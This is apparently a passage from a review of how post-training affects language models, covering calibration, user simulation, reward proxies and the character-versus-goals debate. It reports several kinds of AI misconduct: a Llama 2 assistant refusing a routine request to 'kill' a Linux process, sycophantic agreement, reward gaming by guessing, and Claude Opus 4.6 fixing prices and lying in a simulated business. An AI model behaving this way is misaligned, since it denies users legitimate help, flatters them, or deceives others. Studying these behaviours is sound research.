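Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured accuracy using only each model's most probable answer. Sharpening the probabilities wouldn't change that answer, so the assistants must have improved in some other way too. Post-training itself caused most of the added error, and the chat format caused a little. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the user supplied it, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence.

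The type of post-training also affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and the version trained on demonstrations, which had both learned from log loss, were fairly well calibrated. The version with further training on preference pairs was much worse. Even without training on rewards, base models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned before answering, usually because they were underconfident.

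### Assistants that fail to play users

Developers often test one model by having another play a customer or a student. Post-training can create a conflict with the role-playing prompt that the base model didn't have. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, the simulated user had a list of private wishes for a trip, and the travel assistant opened by asking how the user was. The real person and the base model both replied that they were fine. The post-trained model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating and Covid precautions.

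Across several model families, post-trained models expressed three to seven times as many of these wishes per message as people or base models did. The count is somewhat inflated because post-trained models copied the list's wording, which made their wishes easier to detect. Base models, however, sometimes go off topic. Kang and colleagues got their best overall results by having a base model write several candidate messages and an assistant choose one without editing it.

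In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for the cause of what they call assistant bias, the tendency of simulated users to cooperate until the task is finished, when real users often get annoyed and leave. They had a model reflect on 720 conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant, and took the difference between its average internal activity in the two roles. Adding this difference to Qwen 3.5 9B's internal activity as it wrote made its messages shorter and more casual. At the best layer, the messages' rating for resembling a user's rose from 1.5 to 3.8 out of 5.

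They then used 735 real conversations that users had abandoned, and asked models at each turn whether the user would leave. GPT-5.4 predicted that the user would leave in only 26% of the conversations. The adjustment raised the Qwen model's figure from 48% to 67%, which made it more like users in general, but it didn't make the model better at imitating a particular user. The adjusted model never picked the right moment more than 6% of the time, and at the strongest setting it predicted that about 15% of users would leave after the first exchange. In a tutoring simulation, the adjustment also exaggerated the behaviour that the prompt described, by 18 percentage points on average.

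### The reward stands in for the goal

A reward model is a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. Its score is a substitute for the user's goal, such as getting a persuasive letter, just as the probability of the text was before. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, also call this an objective mismatch, and note that reward models typically agree with new human judgements only 60–75% of the time. They add that few researchers take a low log loss as proof that an assistant is helpful, but researchers commonly assume that a model is improving as long as its reward is rising.

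Training on rewards can also give a mistaken preference more influence than training on prediction does. In the earlier example, half of all letters are stirring and move readers by 6 points, and half are factual and move them by 10. Suppose raters score the stirring letters half a point higher than the factual ones.

| Training | Share of stirring letters | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
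| Prediction, asked for a letter | 50% | 8.0 points |
| Prediction, asked for a "persuasive" letter | 83% | 6.7 points |
| Reward from raters, $\beta=0.25$ | 88% | 6.5 points |
| Reward from raters, $\beta=0.1$ | 99% | 6.0 points |

A predictor reproduces people's mistaken idea of persuasive writing about as often as it occurs in the text, but reward training pushes the model further toward that idea as the penalty weakens. Reward training can amplify human raters' typicality bias in the same way. If the reward instead measured how much readers' opinions changed, the same training would favour the factual letters.

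Lambert and Calandra mention a Llama 2 assistant that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. Refusing requests with violent words had presumably scored well in training. Direct preference optimisation learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. This removes one source of mismatch, but the preferences themselves can still differ from what later users want.

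Preference training can also encourage a model to agree with the user. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one position in the text to another. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B already had some heads that carry the user's stated opinion and others that retrieve the answer. Post-training left the answer heads almost unchanged but more than doubled the effect of the ten strongest opinion heads, from 0.051 to 0.116. The comparison can't show whether rewards or demonstrations were responsible.

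Automatic checks reduce this problem because flattery doesn't affect a proof checker's result, but they still reward only what they measure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats a point from Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Under that rule, guessing never lowers a model's score, even when the user would much prefer to be told that the answer is uncertain.

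### A character or a goal-pursuing system

Researchers disagree about what post-training produces. If it selects a character, as in the persona selection model, the network still predicts text, and conflicts arise when a prompt asks for something the Assistant wouldn't usually write. If it builds a system with its own goals, conflicts arise when a prompt asks the system to pursue different goals from the ones it learned through rewards.

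Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the network has goals apart from the Assistant's. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In between, a simple mechanism might learn to switch to whichever character keeps a user talking. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

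Evidence from inside networks mostly supports the character view. Marks and colleagues cite work that found a direction in the network's activity separating the Assistant from other characters. The same direction existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. In another study they cite, fewer than 1% of the internal features examined were specific to the post-trained model. The sycophancy result also fits, because post-training strengthened parts that already existed.

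Evidence on whether post-training adds new abilities is more mixed. Karouzos and colleagues found that every version of Olmo 3, including the base model, solved 94–97% of school mathematics problems at least once in 16 attempts, though the problems were easy. Post-training mainly made success more reliable, raising the single-attempt success rate from 56% to 93% for Think. Marks and colleagues cite one 2025 study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, which suggests that post-training adds little new ability, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

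The purely predictive version of the character view is hard to defend for current assistants. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, without chat formatting, it always changed the subject. An accurate predictor would presumably have continued the list. Like the coin toss that tended to come up in the Assistant's favour, this suggests that the Assistant's traits can spread to text outside its own replies. The network doesn't need separate goals for this to happen.

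Goal-directed behaviour also doesn't show whether a model is pursuing rewards or playing a character. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations after researchers instructed it to maximise profits. A system built to pursue rewards might do that, but so might a model playing a ruthless manager, a character common in the training text. We would have stronger evidence against the character view if a model did something that its rewards encouraged but that no plausible person or fictional character would do.

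Heavier reward training could produce goal-directed behaviour without any character behind it. Networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone, with no human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues expect post-trained models to become less like their base models as reward training grows. They had not noticed the character view becoming less useful during 2025, when developers substantially expanded post-training, but they did not measure this.
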